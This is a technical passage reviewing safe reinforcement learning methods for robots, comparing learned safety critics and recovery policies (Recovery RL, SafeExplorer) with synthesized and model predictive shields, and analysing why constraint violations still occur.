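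The second version of *Recovery RL* instead uses a planner, with networks trained to predict the next state from the current state and action. When the filter rejects a proposal, the planner tries 400 action sequences in the learned model and adds up the critic's estimates along each predicted path. It then draws new sequences resembling the best 40, does this for five rounds, and carries out only the first action of the result. The sequences are 5 steps long in the simpler navigation tasks and 15 in the maze. For camera images, another network first compresses each picture into a short list of numbers for the planner to use.

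In the block-lifting tasks, planning did better than the trained recovery network. The researchers suspect that planning compensates for the critic's errors. That seems plausible, since the planner sums the critic's estimates over several states, so an underestimate for one state matters less. But the planner also picks the best-scoring of many simulated futures, so it can exploit errors in the learned model, which is trained on the same limited data as the critic.

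*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) assumes an exact model and builds on an existing method, model predictive shielding, which simulates the proposed action followed by a simple backup policy such as full braking. If the simulated robot reaches a safe standstill within a fixed number of steps, the filter accepts the action. Otherwise the real robot follows the backup policy. The test is sound and uses simulation during the run instead of solving a game in advance.

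A braking policy does not account for the task, however, so a robot stops in front of an obstacle even if it could safely drive around it. Banerjee and colleagues therefore search five steps ahead for a better substitute. They score each plan by the rewards along the way plus the task policy's own value estimate for the last state, and they require every state on the path to pass the backup test. The robot takes the first action and plans again at the next step if needed. If the search finds nothing, the robot falls back on the simple backup policy, so a bad search lowers the reward but does not make the robot less safe.

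The guarantee depends on a perfect, deterministic model, which researchers who train safety critics don't have. Planning after each rejected action also took about 0.4 seconds on average in the unoptimised Python implementation, during which a robot moving at one metre per second would travel 40 centimetres.

### Learning from somebody else's action

Suppose the task buffer stored the action that the cleaning robot carried out instead of the false record. The filter always replaces a proposal to steer closer at 2 cells, so the algorithm would record each such proposal as steering away, and the buffer would never contain a result of proposing "closer" there. The reward critic would fill this gap by generalising from 3, 4 and 5 cells, where steering closer always turned out well. The task policy would keep making the same proposal, and the filter would keep rejecting it.

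*Recovery RL* relabels the transition, which means that the task buffer pairs the outcome with the proposed action. From the task policy's side, this amounts to training in a modified environment with its own transition probabilities P′:

- P′(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a) if the filter accepts a in state s
- P′(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a_rec) if the filter rejects a, where a_rec is the recovery action

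In this environment, proposing to steer closer at 2 cells takes the robot to 3 cells. A task policy that always proposes this alternates between 7 and 8 points, while one that goes straight earns 8 every time. The task policy can therefore learn that going straight is better, after which the overrides stop.

When relabelling was removed in one of the block-lifting tasks, the robot rarely lifted the block.

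*Recovery RL* acknowledges a drawback of relabelling in its supplement. P′ depends on the safety critic and the recovery policy, which both keep learning, so the modified environment changes even within an episode. The task buffer holds up to a million transitions (100,000 in the manipulation tasks). If the critic later accepts an action it used to reject, the buffer still contains the old consequences. Freezing the critic and the recovery policy after pretraining would make P′ a fixed environment, to which the standard theory applies. In the same ablation, freezing them hurt performance much less than skipping the pretraining.

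Relabelling also attaches no penalty to a dangerous proposal. It corresponds to the option in Alshiekh and colleagues' work that gives the rejected action its replacement's reward. If a recovery action earns a high reward, the task policy can learn to propose dangerous actions in order to trigger it. This is acceptable as long as the filter stays on.

For each override, Banerjee and colleagues store the rejected proposal with a large negative reward and no next state, and separately store the substitute action with its real outcome. The task policy thus learns to avoid the proposal and also trains on a good alternative, since the planner takes the task into account when choosing the substitute. The designer has to choose the size of the penalty, though, and it applies even when the override did not hurt task performance.

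### Overrides in on-policy training

Relabelling suits off-policy algorithms, which learn from stored transitions regardless of what chose the actions. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used alternative, is on-policy. It runs the current policy, then makes actions that led to better returns than expected more likely and the others less likely. This update is correct only if the current policy chose those actions.

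In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) adapt PPO for simulated walking robots that use a recovery controller trained beforehand. The designer defines a safe region around the upright pose, measured by height and tilt. When the robot leaves this region, the recovery controller takes over until the robot is back inside. If PPO treats the controller's actions as the task policy's own, each update pulls the task policy towards the controller's behaviour. The adaptation is meant to remove this bias.

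The usual remedy, importance sampling, reweights each action by how likely the task policy was to choose it compared with the policy that did choose it. But this recovery controller always picks the same action in the same state, so it has no probability density to divide by. Daneshmand and colleagues avoid the division altogether. The probability of a whole run is a product of four kinds of factor: the starting state, the task policy's choices inside the region, the recovery controller's choices outside it, and the environment's transitions. Only the task policy's choices depend on the parameters θ that PPO is adjusting. When one differentiates the product, the other factors contribute nothing, which leaves

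∇J = E[ (sum over steps inside the region of ∇ log π(a | s)) · return of the whole run ]

Here J is the expected return of the composite policy, π(a | s) is the probability that the task policy chooses action a in state s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to change θ to make that choice more likely. In practice, the algorithm masks the recovery steps, so they add no gradient terms to the task policy's update, but their rewards still count towards the return. If a reckless step inside the region leads to a fall during recovery, the update therefore attributes the fall to that step. Goodall and Belardinelli's *RECREG* also uses masked updates.

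Daneshmand and colleagues' proof requires that the switch to the recovery controller depend only on the state. *Recovery RL*'s filter evaluates the proposed action, so how often it intervenes depends on θ, and Daneshmand and colleagues say their theorem does not cover such filters.

Suppose that at 2 cells the cleaning robot's task policy proposes steering closer with probability 0.1, which leads to an override and 7 points, and otherwise goes straight for 8 points. The average is 7.9, so rejected proposals score 0.9 points below average and accepted ones 0.1 above. Both correctly push the policy away from steering closer, but the rejected proposals contribute nine tenths of the gradient and the accepted ones one tenth. Masking the overridden steps would therefore leave only a tenth of the gradient.

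Relabelling keeps both contributions. Daneshmand and colleagues call relabelling a source of bias when it is used in an on-policy update, but the example suggests that this is too strong, at least while the critic and the recovery policy stay fixed. Even in their own setting, the task policy's proposals outside the region don't affect what happens next, so the contributions from those proposals should average out to zero, adding noise but no bias.

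With masking, though, the task policy learns nothing about how to behave outside the region. *SafeExplorer* therefore adds a second training signal that makes the task policy more likely to copy the recovery controller's actions, but only from recoveries that brought the robot back inside. Without that condition, the task policy would also copy the actions that led to falls.

They also replace the learned value estimates during a recovery with a formula. The robot earns no reward while the controller is running, so a successful recovery lasting k steps is worth γᵏ times the value of the state where it ends. With their γ of 0.99, a recovery of 159 steps, the average length for one of the robots, is worth about 20% of that value. This strongly favors task policies that stay inside the region.

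### When control returns

In *Recovery RL*, the filter tests a new proposal from the task policy at every step, and the task policy regains control as soon as one passes, so there is no separate rule for handing control back. Earlier work on reset policies aimed to return the robot to its starting position, which *Recovery RL* considers impractical or inefficient in many settings. Its recovery policy only has to reach a nearby state that the critic rates as safe enough.

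If the test is sound, the task policy can safely resume control at once, because every accepted action leaves the fallback available. With a learned critic, each return to the task policy relies on another estimate close to the threshold, where a small error is enough to change the decision. If 1% of such decisions were wrong, independently of each other, the chance of at least one mistake in 30 decisions would be 26%. In reality the errors are not independent, because a network that is wrong about a state will be wrong there on every visit until training corrects it.

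Switching can also repeat indefinitely. If the cleaning robot's task policy has not yet learned to go straight, it steers closer at 3 cells, the filter overrides it at 2, and the robot zigzags between the two distances. On real hardware, this would cause jerky movements and extra wear.

Thermostats avoid this problem with two thresholds, one for switching on and another for switching off. If the recovery policy still took over at 2 cells but kept control until the robot reached 5, control would switch a third as often. The robot would still spend half its time under the recovery policy, though, and its average distance from the wall would rise from 2.5 to 3.5 cells, lowering its score by one point per step.

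Choosing a better substitute action works better here than adding a second threshold. If the filter replaced "closer" with the nearest permitted action, as Corsi and colleagues do in their shields, the robot would go straight at 2 cells and earn the full 8 points. The filter would override every step, so the number of overrides alone doesn't measure how well the arrangement works.

*SafeExplorer* returns control at the same boundary where it took over, and if the robot immediately leaves the safe region again, a new recovery begins. Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, had a weak recovery controller that completed only 70 to 91% of its recoveries when the researchers replayed them. Daneshmand and colleagues report that under the competing methods, Ant's task policy kept returning to unsafe states, the recoveries kept failing, and the policy never learned to avoid those states. They credit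 the selective copying of successful recoveries with breaking this cycle. They also widen the safe region during training, which makes the controller intervene less often.

Even with a sound test, the robot can get stuck at the boundary. In the hardest task in Banerjee and colleagues' experiments, the goal is behind two rotating circular walls, each with a small opening. Under plain model predictive shielding, the backup policy pushed the robot back outside whenever it approached the first opening, and most runs still had not got past it by the end of training. For one type of robot, the shield intervened about 240 times per episode, compared with 24 when the planner chose the substitute actions. In many of the tasks, plain shielding intervened more often as training went on, because the task policy explored less and headed more directly for the goal, so it kept running into the same obstacle.

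## Why violations still happen when a recovery policy is in place

Robots with a learned critic and a recovery policy sometimes get stuck at a boundary, which wastes time but does no damage. They also crash, and the remedy depends on whether the critic or the recovery policy failed.

### Missed danger, failed escape and late warning

Crashes can be classified exactly using the winning region of a synthesized shield, which is the set of states from which the robot can still stay safe. In a deterministic environment, every crash can be traced to one action that took the robot out of this region. The crash is a detection failure if the task policy proposed that action and the critic accepted it, and a recovery failure if the recovery policy chose it when a safe action was available.

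When the critic warns too late, the resulting violation is a detection failure, even though it looks like a recovery failure. The critic accepted the braking robot's fatal acceleration at 54 cells, and by the time it raised an alarm, no recovery policy could have prevented the crash.

Researchers who train a safety critic usually have no winning region, so they cannot identify the fatal action. They can record which policy was in control when the violation happened, but if they classify violations this way, they count late warnings as failed recoveries.

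When outcomes are partly random, some violations happen without any error. An action with a true risk of 4% passes a 5% threshold, and it leads to a violation about one time in 25. In the record, such a violation looks like one where the critic underestimated the risk.

### What Recovery RL measured

The original evidence comes from *Recovery RL*, which ran each algorithm with ten random seeds on each of six simulated tasks. In three tasks, a point that knows its own position navigates around obstacles. In the fourth, the point navigates a maze using only camera images. In the fifth, a gripper has to lift a red block out from among others without toppling any. The sixth adds a second arm that swings back and forth through the workspace, and touching it also counts as a violation.

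The physical test used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot whose cable-driven arms move somewhat imprecisely. The robot had to bring the tip of its arm within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. The policies received only a 48-by-64-pixel overhead image. Each algorithm ran three times.

The simulated tests compared Recovery RL with five earlier safe-learning methods, all of which train a single policy to pursue reward and safety together. Three, including SQRL, add the critic's risk estimate to the policy's training objective with a weight. Of the other two, one subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward for each violation, and the other subtracts the critic's estimate. Four of the five used the same pretrained critic as Recovery RL, so the comparison mostly shows the effect of handing control to a separate policy. The tests on the physical robot compared Recovery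 RL only with one of the weighted methods and a learner that ignored safety.

The score was the number of successes divided by the number of violations, counted from the start of online training, with 1 added to each number to avoid dividing by zero. In the *Recovery RL* paper, the method scored 2 to 20 times better than the next best method in simulation and 3 times better on the robot. The project web page gives 2 to 80 times and 12 times instead, with no explanation for the difference.

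Such a ratio is a poor measure of how many accidents happened. If two methods each reach 1,000 successes, one with 49 violations and the other with 999, the first scores 20 times better. It would also score 20 times better with no violations against the other's 19. A single violation halves the score of an otherwise clean run, however long the run was.

*Recovery RL* shows absolute violation counts only as curves. In these curves, the method is among the safest in all the simulated tasks, and where a competitor had fewer violations, Recovery RL had more successes. The competitors typically succeeded about as often but violated constraints much more. The counts exclude the violations that the researchers staged beforehand to collect offline data.

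Srinivasan and colleagues trained their SQRL agents first in a setting where failures were tolerable, then on a harder task with the critic switched on. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent fell in 1% of the time while learning. A simulated four-legged robot that had practised at 0.3 metres per second fell about 5% of the time while learning to run at 0.4, and the same learner without a critic fell about three times as often. A simulated hand that rotated a cube dropped it less often with SQRL than with any other method tested, but the learner without a critic rotated it better.

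A 5% fall rate is a clear improvement, but on a real robot it would still mean about 50 falls in 1,000 attempts. Srinivasan and colleagues do not separate the falls that came without warning from those where no sampled action was good enough.

### Which policy was in control

The supplement to *Recovery RL* makes that separation as far as the available data allow, by giving the share of violations in each task that happened while the recovery policy was in control. The table below leaves out two navigation tasks with few or no violations. Its last column gives the warning distance for a violation that is certain to happen, calculated from the published settings as before.

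| Task | Share with the trained recovery network | Share with the planner | Longest warning in moves (network / planner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block lifting | 0.95 | 0.98 | 4 / 6 |
| Maze, position known | 0.83 | 0.86 | 2 / 2 |
| Maze from images | 0.72 | 0.58 | 5 / 5 |
| Block lifting with moving arm | 0.55 | 0.27 | 6 / 8 |
| Physical robot with camera | 0 | not run | 5 |

In plain block lifting, nearly every violation came after the critic had already rejected an action. The paper concludes that the critic predicted these violations and the recovery policy could not prevent them. However, the figures would look the same if the critic recognised danger only one move before a block toppled, and the paper acknowledges in a caption that it attributes late warnings to the recovery policy. If the share of violations that came after a rejection is close to 1, that rules out a critic that notices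 nothing, but it doesn't show that the robot could still have avoided the violation.

The comparison between the two kinds of recovery is also inconclusive. The planner did better than the trained network in block lifting, which suggests that the network's escapes were poor. But the researchers tuned the two versions separately, and some of the planner's advantage may come from earlier warnings. Its settings allow a warning six moves ahead, compared with four for the network.

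The maze settings allow only two moves of warning. If the point needs more than two moves to turn away from a wall, much of the 83 to 86% would be late warnings. One could test this by restarting the simulation at each alarm and searching for a sequence of actions that avoids the wall.

Where few of the violations happen during recovery, the critic is more likely to be the cause. With the moving arm, 45% of the violations under the recovery network happened while the task policy was in control, as did 73% of those under the planner. In these cases, the critic had accepted the preceding action. The paper does not explain the gap between the two versions, but a better recovery policy could produce it without any change in the critic. Out of 100 violations under the network, 55 are failed recoveries and 45 are missed dangers. If the planner cut the failed recoveries to 17 and the critic missed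 the same 45 dangers, the share of failed recoveries would drop to 27%. The share can therefore fall because the recovery policy has improved.

None of the violations on the physical robot happened during a recovery, and *Recovery RL* identifies the quality of the safety critic as the bottleneck there. This is the only result from real hardware in the breakdown, and it comes from three runs. Some of these violations may be accepted risks, because the robot's settings allow a steady risk of up to 4.3% per move and its arms do not always go exactly where the controller sends them. Still, the image-based maze also had more missed dangers than the maze with known positions, though the two had different walls. Both results suggest that danger is harder to predict from images than from coordinates.

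### When the recovery controller itself is weak

The breakdown counts only recoveries that ended in a violation, so it gives no success rate. The 95 failed recoveries among 100 violations could come from 200 attempts or from 100,000. Daneshmand and colleagues measured the success rate for their *SafeExplorer* method on simulated walking robots. They recorded every state in which a robot left its safe region during one training run, restarted the recovery controller from each one, and counted how often the robot stayed upright.

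On HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional runner, and on a model of the four-legged Unitree Go1, at least 97% of the recoveries succeeded. On Ant, the results depended on the task policy's training. Under the full method, Ant left the region 16,366 times and 91.3% of the recoveries succeeded, so roughly 1,400 failed. Without the step that copies successful recoveries, it left 35,150 times and 70.4% succeeded, so roughly 10,400 failed.

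Both Ant runs used the same frozen controller, so its reliability depended on the states in which the task policy handed over control. Testing it from states that the designer picks can therefore be misleading. Daneshmand and colleagues suspect that Ant's controller is weak because they trained it with a penalty on large control signals, which discourages strong corrections. They did not retrain it to check.

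The table lists total falls during training, averaged over ten seeds. It includes PPO without recovery and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which trains a single policy under a limit on expected falls.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no recovery | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| Port of Recovery RL | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |

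On Ant, the port of Recovery RL fell 38% more often than PPO without a recovery controller and earned almost no reward (76 points against SafeExplorer's 2,698). CPO fell about as rarely as SafeExplorer but earned less than half its reward. Adding a weak recovery controller can therefore make a robot less safe. Daneshmand and colleagues saw the same effect on a fourth simulated robot, Walker2D, where poor recovery controllers led to about three times as many falls as plain PPO.

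The comparison provides little evidence about Recovery RL's critic, because Daneshmand and colleagues replaced it with SafeExplorer's safe-region trigger. They also moved the method from off-policy learning to PPO, and their port keeps only Recovery RL's relabelling of overridden actions. Tuning the port helped somewhat, but its best version on Ant still fell 15,628 times. On Go1, the port's falls at two of three settings were not clearly different from SafeExplorer's, given the spread between seeds.

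SafeExplorer's results show how much the task policy matters. When the method masked the recovery steps but did not copy successful recoveries, Ant fell about 50,000 times over five seeds. With the full method, the task policy improved enough to work without the recovery controller. When Daneshmand and colleagues switched the controller off after training, Ant still earned a reward of 3,124, compared with 299 for plain PPO.

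In another experiment, they isolated the timing of the warning by fixing the size of the safe region throughout training, so that a larger region meant a later handover to the same controller. On Ant, falls rose from 4 at a quarter of the normal maximum size to 8,233 at half, 17,854 at three quarters and 25,700 at full size. A late handover alone can therefore make a usable controller fail. At a quarter size, though, the robot earned only 990 points, about what it would get for standing still through a 1,000-step episode at one point per step.

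With the full-size safe region, HalfCheetah shows a pure detection failure. The region was so large that the robot fell before leaving it, so the recovery controller did not take over in any of the ten runs, and the robot fell 3,746 times on average. Handing over as early as possible can also lead to more falls than handing over later. Go1 fell 2,010 times with the smallest region, which triggers the earliest handover, and 390 times with the half-size region.

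SafeExplorer's fall counts also depend on whether they include falls from pretraining the recovery controller. Ant's controller fell 17,723 times before task training began. Counting pretraining falls against a single training run reduces the advantage over PPO from a factor of 43 to 2.0 on Ant, from 255 to 21.3 on HalfCheetah, and from 21 to 2.8 on Go1. If the controller is reused across 40 runs, the factor for Ant rises back to 29. Daneshmand and colleagues argue that pretraining falls happen in simulation or in a controlled rig, where they do little harm. They also recommend testing a controller before any task training, from the kinds of states in which it would take over. In the Walker2D study, this test predicted how the controller would perform in use, but the controller's training score did not.

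### Calling a person instead

*Recovery RL* concludes from its breakdown of violations that if the critic detects danger before most of them, it could still be used to alert a human supervisor in tasks where a recovery policy is hard to learn. Block lifting supports this idea best, since the recovery policy was already active in 95 to 98% of violations there.

A person would need enough time to act. In block lifting, the longest warning of a certain violation is six moves. At ten moves per second, that would be 0.6 seconds, barely enough for a supervisor to look up. Relying on a person is more realistic if the robot can stop safely and wait. A gripper often can when nothing has started to tip, but a running robot can't in mid-stride. When the robot can wait, holding still is the recovery action, and the person only has to sort out the situation afterwards.

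The number of alarms also matters, but the breakdown covers only those that preceded a violation. A critic that rejected every action would achieve a perfect share but call the supervisor at every step. In the Ant run under the full SafeExplorer method, 16,366 departures from the safe region over about 111 hours of simulated robot time amount to one call every 24 seconds. That trigger is deliberately cautious, and a learned critic might call less often. Calls should also become less frequent with training. The *Recovery RL* project page describes a maze agent that at first switches repeatedly between the task and recovery policies but hardly needs the recovery policy by the end.

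A human supervisor can't step in if the safety critic doesn't raise an alarm. With the moving arm, the recovery policy was active for only 27 to 55% of violations, so a supervisor relying on the critic would have missed the rest. On the surgical robot, the only physical machine in the study, the critic would not have raised an alarm before any of the violations.

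## What a synthesized shield guarantees that a learned critic does not

A synthesized shield rules out missed dangers like those on the surgical robot by proof, provided that four premises are true:

1. The specification describes the harm that people want to prevent.
2. The safety abstraction includes everything the environment can do.
3. The shield receives the correct state.
4. The computation of the permitted actions contains no mistake.

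If the system also starts in the winning region and the shield stays on, no violation ever happens, whatever the learner proposes.

### The proof and its premises

The proof is by induction. By construction, the winning region contains no unsafe state, and in each of its states the shield permits at least one action. Every permitted action keeps the system in the region, whatever the environment does, so a system that starts there never reaches an unsafe state. The proof doesn't depend on how the learner chooses among the permitted actions, so the guarantee covers an untrained policy, a well-trained one, and one deliberately trained to reach unsafe states.

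Alshiekh and colleagues prove this for a shield that tracks two automata, one for the specification and one for the abstraction. They show that the specification's automaton can enter its error state only after the abstraction's automaton has entered its own, so a violation can happen only after the environment has done something that the abstraction excludes.

A shield's guarantee doesn't cover harms that the designer leaves out of the specification. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield for Seaquest enforced only rules about when the submarine surfaced, so an enemy could still sink it without breaking any of them. Goodall and Belardinelli used the same game and added a requirement that nothing hits the submarine.

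In the water tank, the premise about the abstraction fails if higher pressure in the pipe pushes the inflow above the assumed maximum of 2 litres per second. At 2.5 litres per second, three seconds of inflow would raise the level from 93 litres, where the shield still allows the valve to open, to 100.5 litres, and the tank would overflow.

Wrong observations have the same effect. If the braking robot's sensor reports 60 free cells when there are only 50, the rule permits speed 10, which needs 55 to stop. The error also affects the fallback, because the robot uses the same reading to decide when to brake. *Physical AI* warns that a shared failure in sensing, modelling or timing can invalidate both the permission to act and the assumptions behind the fallback. If the designer knows that the sensor is never off by more than ten cells, the shield can subtract ten from every reading and stay safe.

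A shield has to compute its answer quickly as well as correctly. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) found that a shield that solves a logical formula at every step made each decision take 31 to 40 times as long. If the network alone needs a millisecond, a 40-fold slowdown is acceptable at ten decisions per second but not at a hundred. A shield that looks up its answer in a table avoids this delay.

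The learned filter also depends on the specification, since its labels mark only the violations that the designer thought of. In place of the abstraction and the computation, *Recovery RL* relies on the critic being correct and the recovery policy's actions lowering the critic's value to protect the robot. An engineer can ask the water company whether the figure of 2 litres per second is right, but there is no comparable way to check that a trained network is correct.

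### Any task policy, and a way out of every state

The guarantee for every task policy matters because the task policy changes throughout training. If a critic evaluates the composite policy, its estimates become outdated as the task policy learns. Goodall and Belardinelli avoid this by evaluating the recovery policy, and their safety theorem holds for any task policy.

Whatever policy is chosen, a critic trained on finite data can also make mistakes that the task policy learns to exploit. Suppose the critic wrongly accepts one in every 1,000 dangerous actions. A task policy that proposes ten dangerous actions per run at random gets one past the filter in about 1% of runs. But if the wrongly accepted action earns a high reward, the task policy will learn to propose it in every run. A sound shield has no such mistakes to exploit.

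The proof also guarantees that the robot never reaches a state in which every action is forbidden. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reserve the name "proper shield" for shields with this property and point out that most shielding techniques lack it. Before deployment, they use a logical tool to check whether a safe action exists for every possible observation and state of the shield's memory. If the tool finds a case without one, the engineers have to change the requirements or the robot.

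A learned filter can lose this property in three ways. The first is through its definition. If the filter discounts future failures, it accepts actions that lead to states where failure is unavoidable. A threshold above zero has a similar effect, even without a discount. Suppose that pushing a cup has a 2% chance of leaving it falling off the table and is otherwise harmless. A filter with a 5% threshold allows the push, even though no action can save the cup once it is falling. Probabilistic shields with such a threshold have the same problem.

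The property can also fail because the critic underestimates a risk or the recovery policy is badly trained. *Recovery RL* executes the recovery policy's action without checking it against the threshold. The robot can therefore crash if the recovery network outputs an unsafe action, even when a safe one exists.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, that action could lead to a violation whatever the learner did afterwards. They call this property minimal interference.

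Imperfect training of the recovery policy most directly harms minimal interference. If a car's recovery policy has learned to brake but not to steer, a perfectly accurate critic for that policy would reject every speed from which the car cannot stop in time, even if it could easily steer around the obstacle. The car would be safe but slower than necessary. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore require only that the recovery policy be good enough from the starting states, and note that a better policy lets the filter accept more actions.

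### A limit on the risk of a whole run

The classical shield's guarantee covers the whole run because it rules out a violation at every step. Once a designer tolerates some risk, limiting the risk at each step no longer limits the risk over the whole run, even if the probabilities are exact.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows with a small example that checking each action separately can let the total risk exceed the limit. Every run ends with a step that carries an unavoidable 10% risk of a violation. In each of the two steps before it, the agent can take a harmless action or one that adds another 10% risk. Suppose the designer allows a total risk of 20%. If the filter assumes the safest behaviour after each risky action, it calculates a total of 1 − 0.9², or 19%, and accepts the action in both steps. An agent that takes both risky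 actions has a total risk of 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%.

To prevent this, the filter has to track whether the agent has already taken a risk. But memory alone doesn't restore everything the classical shield offered. Heck and colleagues prove that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can keep every policy within the limit and also leave every safe policy unchanged.

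The proof uses an environment with five states, which can be illustrated by a robot that enters a left or a right corridor, each with probability 0.5. Each corridor has a safe door and a door that leads to certain disaster. The designer allows a total risk of 50%. A policy that takes the dangerous door only in the left corridor has a risk of exactly 50%, so it is allowed, and so is a policy that takes it only in the right corridor. A policy that takes it in both has a risk of 100%.

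Suppose the robot is in the left corridor and proposes taking the dangerous door. If the shield blocks this, it interferes with a policy that may be within the limit. If the shield allows it, it must block the dangerous door in the right corridor, which interferes with the other safe policy. The correct decision depends on what the robot would have done in the corridor it didn't enter, which no filter can observe.

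This result does not depend on learning. Any filter that tolerates risk, even a shield with a perfect model, has to give up some safety or some freedom. Several methods keep the limit on the whole run and give up freedom. Goodall and Belardinelli do this with their risk budget, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) also derives its safety theorem from a limit on each step.

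A learned critic adds estimation error to this problem, because small underestimates add up over a run just as small accepted risks do.

### Requirements that depend on history

Some requirements concern a sequence of events, like the three-second rule for the water tank's valve. In another experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, a robot must not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. Goodall and Belardinelli require the Seaquest submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver.

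The critic in *Recovery RL* learns from labels on single states, so it can't represent such a requirement. Suppose the submarine is 12 steps below the surface with a diver on board. If it picked up the diver 5 steps ago, it has 25 steps left and can safely dive a little deeper. If it picked up the diver 18 steps ago, it has 12 steps left and must go up immediately. The screen may look the same in both cases. A critic that receives only the screen has to give both the same estimate, somewhere between the two correct values.

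A synthesized shield handles the two cases correctly because its automaton counts the steps. Goodall and Belardinelli's automaton for the 30-step rule has 31 states. A learned critic can use the same automaton by taking the automaton's state as input along with the environment's state, so that a violation again depends only on a single (enlarged) state. This construction is standard in shield synthesis and needs no model of how the submarine moves.

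The enlarged input has up to 31 times as many states, which would normally require more data. But the automaton's rules are known, so one recorded move can produce a training example for every value of the counter. Goodall and Belardinelli test this technique, called counterfactual experience, in their small environments. For Seaquest, instead of building the enlarged state, they train a network with an internal memory to predict the violation from the sequence of images, so the network has to learn the counting itself.

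Kim and colleagues use a history-dependent requirement to improve performance. Their navigation robot must not return to the same region within a set number of steps, which keeps it from driving in circles. In continuous spaces, no program can decide in general whether a safe action always exists under such rules. Kim and colleagues make the question decidable by assuming that the current state and action fully determine the quantities the rule depends on. This again requires a model, but only of the part of the robot's motion that the rule involves.

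### Something to check before deployment

The braking robot's shield is one inequality, u(u + 1)/2 ≤ d, which an engineer can check by hand. For a larger shield, a second program can confirm that every permitted action from the winning region leads back into it, without repeating the original computation. Engineers usually have to test a learned filter in trials, which can easily miss rare failures.

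Corsi, Amir and colleagues show that a policy can pass random testing and still be unsafe. They trained more than 250 task policies for each of two simple navigation tasks and selected the best five. In one of the tasks, none of the five collided in 100 random trials. The researchers then used formal verification, which searches all possible inputs of a network for one that produces a forbidden output, and found inputs at which each of the five could steer into a wall. None of the hundreds of policies they analysed was safe on every input.

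These results are consistent with the trials. A policy that collides in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of having no collisions in 100 runs. Kim and colleagues' unshielded navigation policy succeeded in 98.1% of runs but collided in 1.2%.

Verifying a safety critic in the same way requires a condition written as a formula, such as "if there is an obstacle on the left, the output must not be a left turn". For the critic, the condition is that the estimate exceeds the threshold for every input from which a crash is unavoidable. With a distance sensor, a crash is unavoidable when v(v − 1)/2 is greater than d, so the verification tool could check the critic, but an engineer who can write down this formula already has the shield. With a camera, nobody has such a formula, so the critic can only be checked against more data.

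### Which losses come from learning

Even with unlimited data, an exact critic and a perfectly trained recovery policy, Recovery RL's filter at the published settings would still accept the braking robot's fatal acceleration, allow small risks to add up over a run, and give the two submarines the same estimate. These guarantees are lost because of what the critic is defined to estimate and how the filter uses that estimate. The table sorts the causes of each loss.

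| Property of the shield | Loss through the definition | Loss through finite data | Loss through an imperfect recovery policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds for every task policy | Critic evaluates the composite policy | Task policy finds and exploits errors | None |
| Permitted action in every permitted state | Discount, or threshold above 0 | Critic underestimates risk | Recovery policy misses the safe action |
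| Limit on the whole run | Threshold applies to each step separately | Errors add up over the run | Riskier fallback leaves less of the budget |
| Requirements that depend on history | Labels describe single states | None | None |
| Minimal interference | Critic evaluates the composite policy | Critic overestimates risk | Weak fallback makes safe actions look risky |
| Can be checked before deployment | None | No reference for the critic's estimates | Only trials reveal its quality |

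Only the differences in the last two columns result from learning itself. A researcher can change the definition of safety and still use learning. *Recovery RL* notes that setting γ_risk to 1 and ε to 0 turns its problem into robust optimal control, the worst-case setting in which earlier work had proved safety. A probabilistic shield with an exact model can also fail to limit the risk over a whole run, even though it involves no learning.

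A stricter definition of safety requires a more accurate critic. A neural network almost never outputs exactly 0, so a filter with ε = 0 would reject nearly every action. Researchers use discounts and higher thresholds partly because their critics are inaccurate.

Goodall and Belardinelli's experiments fit this division. They corrected the definition by using the enlarged state, undiscounted risk and a risk budget, and tested the result in environments small enough to store every value in a table. Their method reached the required probability of safety in almost all cases. They attribute the shortfalls, which occurred mainly in the larger environments, to difficulties with estimation and exploration.

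### When the abstraction is wrong

The shield's proof applies only to the abstraction, and the assumption that the abstraction covers the real environment is hard to satisfy. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes known safety-relevant dynamics as a requirement "seldom met in practice". A shield built by taking dynamics estimated from data as exact can violate the specification.

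Suppose the floor in front of the braking robot is icy, so that the robot moves twice at each speed before it slows down. Stopping from speed 10 then takes 110 cells instead of 55. The robot is 55 cells from the wall, the task policy proposes speed 10, and the shield accepts. The robot moves 10 cells, tries to brake, and moves another 10. It now has 35 cells left and needs 90 to stop. On its seventh move, it hits the wall at speed 7.

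After the shield accepts the fatal action, the first sign of a problem comes on the second move, when the robot is still travelling at speed 10 although the shield commanded 9. Alshiekh and colleagues' construction counts any mismatch between the environment and the abstraction as a win for the controller, because a shield only has to work in environments that match its abstraction. The game then moves to what they call a paradise state, from which the controller can never lose. If the shield is built literally, it therefore permits every action, including further acceleration, once there is evidence that it was wrong.

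An engineer can attach an alarm to the same event. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for specifications that state assumptions about the environment separately from requirements on the system. A checker compares each transition with the assumptions. When an assumption fails, the method weakens the specification until a shield exists again, then installs it. According to the paper, the guarantees may no longer hold at the moment of detection. In the ice example, the alarm would come too late. But a robot that first brakes on ice at speed 3 with 30 free cells ahead needs at most 12 cells to stop, so it can safely switch to the longer stopping distances.

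Another approach is to keep updating the model. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier work by Pranger and colleagues that refines the abstraction while the system runs, re-estimates the probabilities and periodically computes a new shield.

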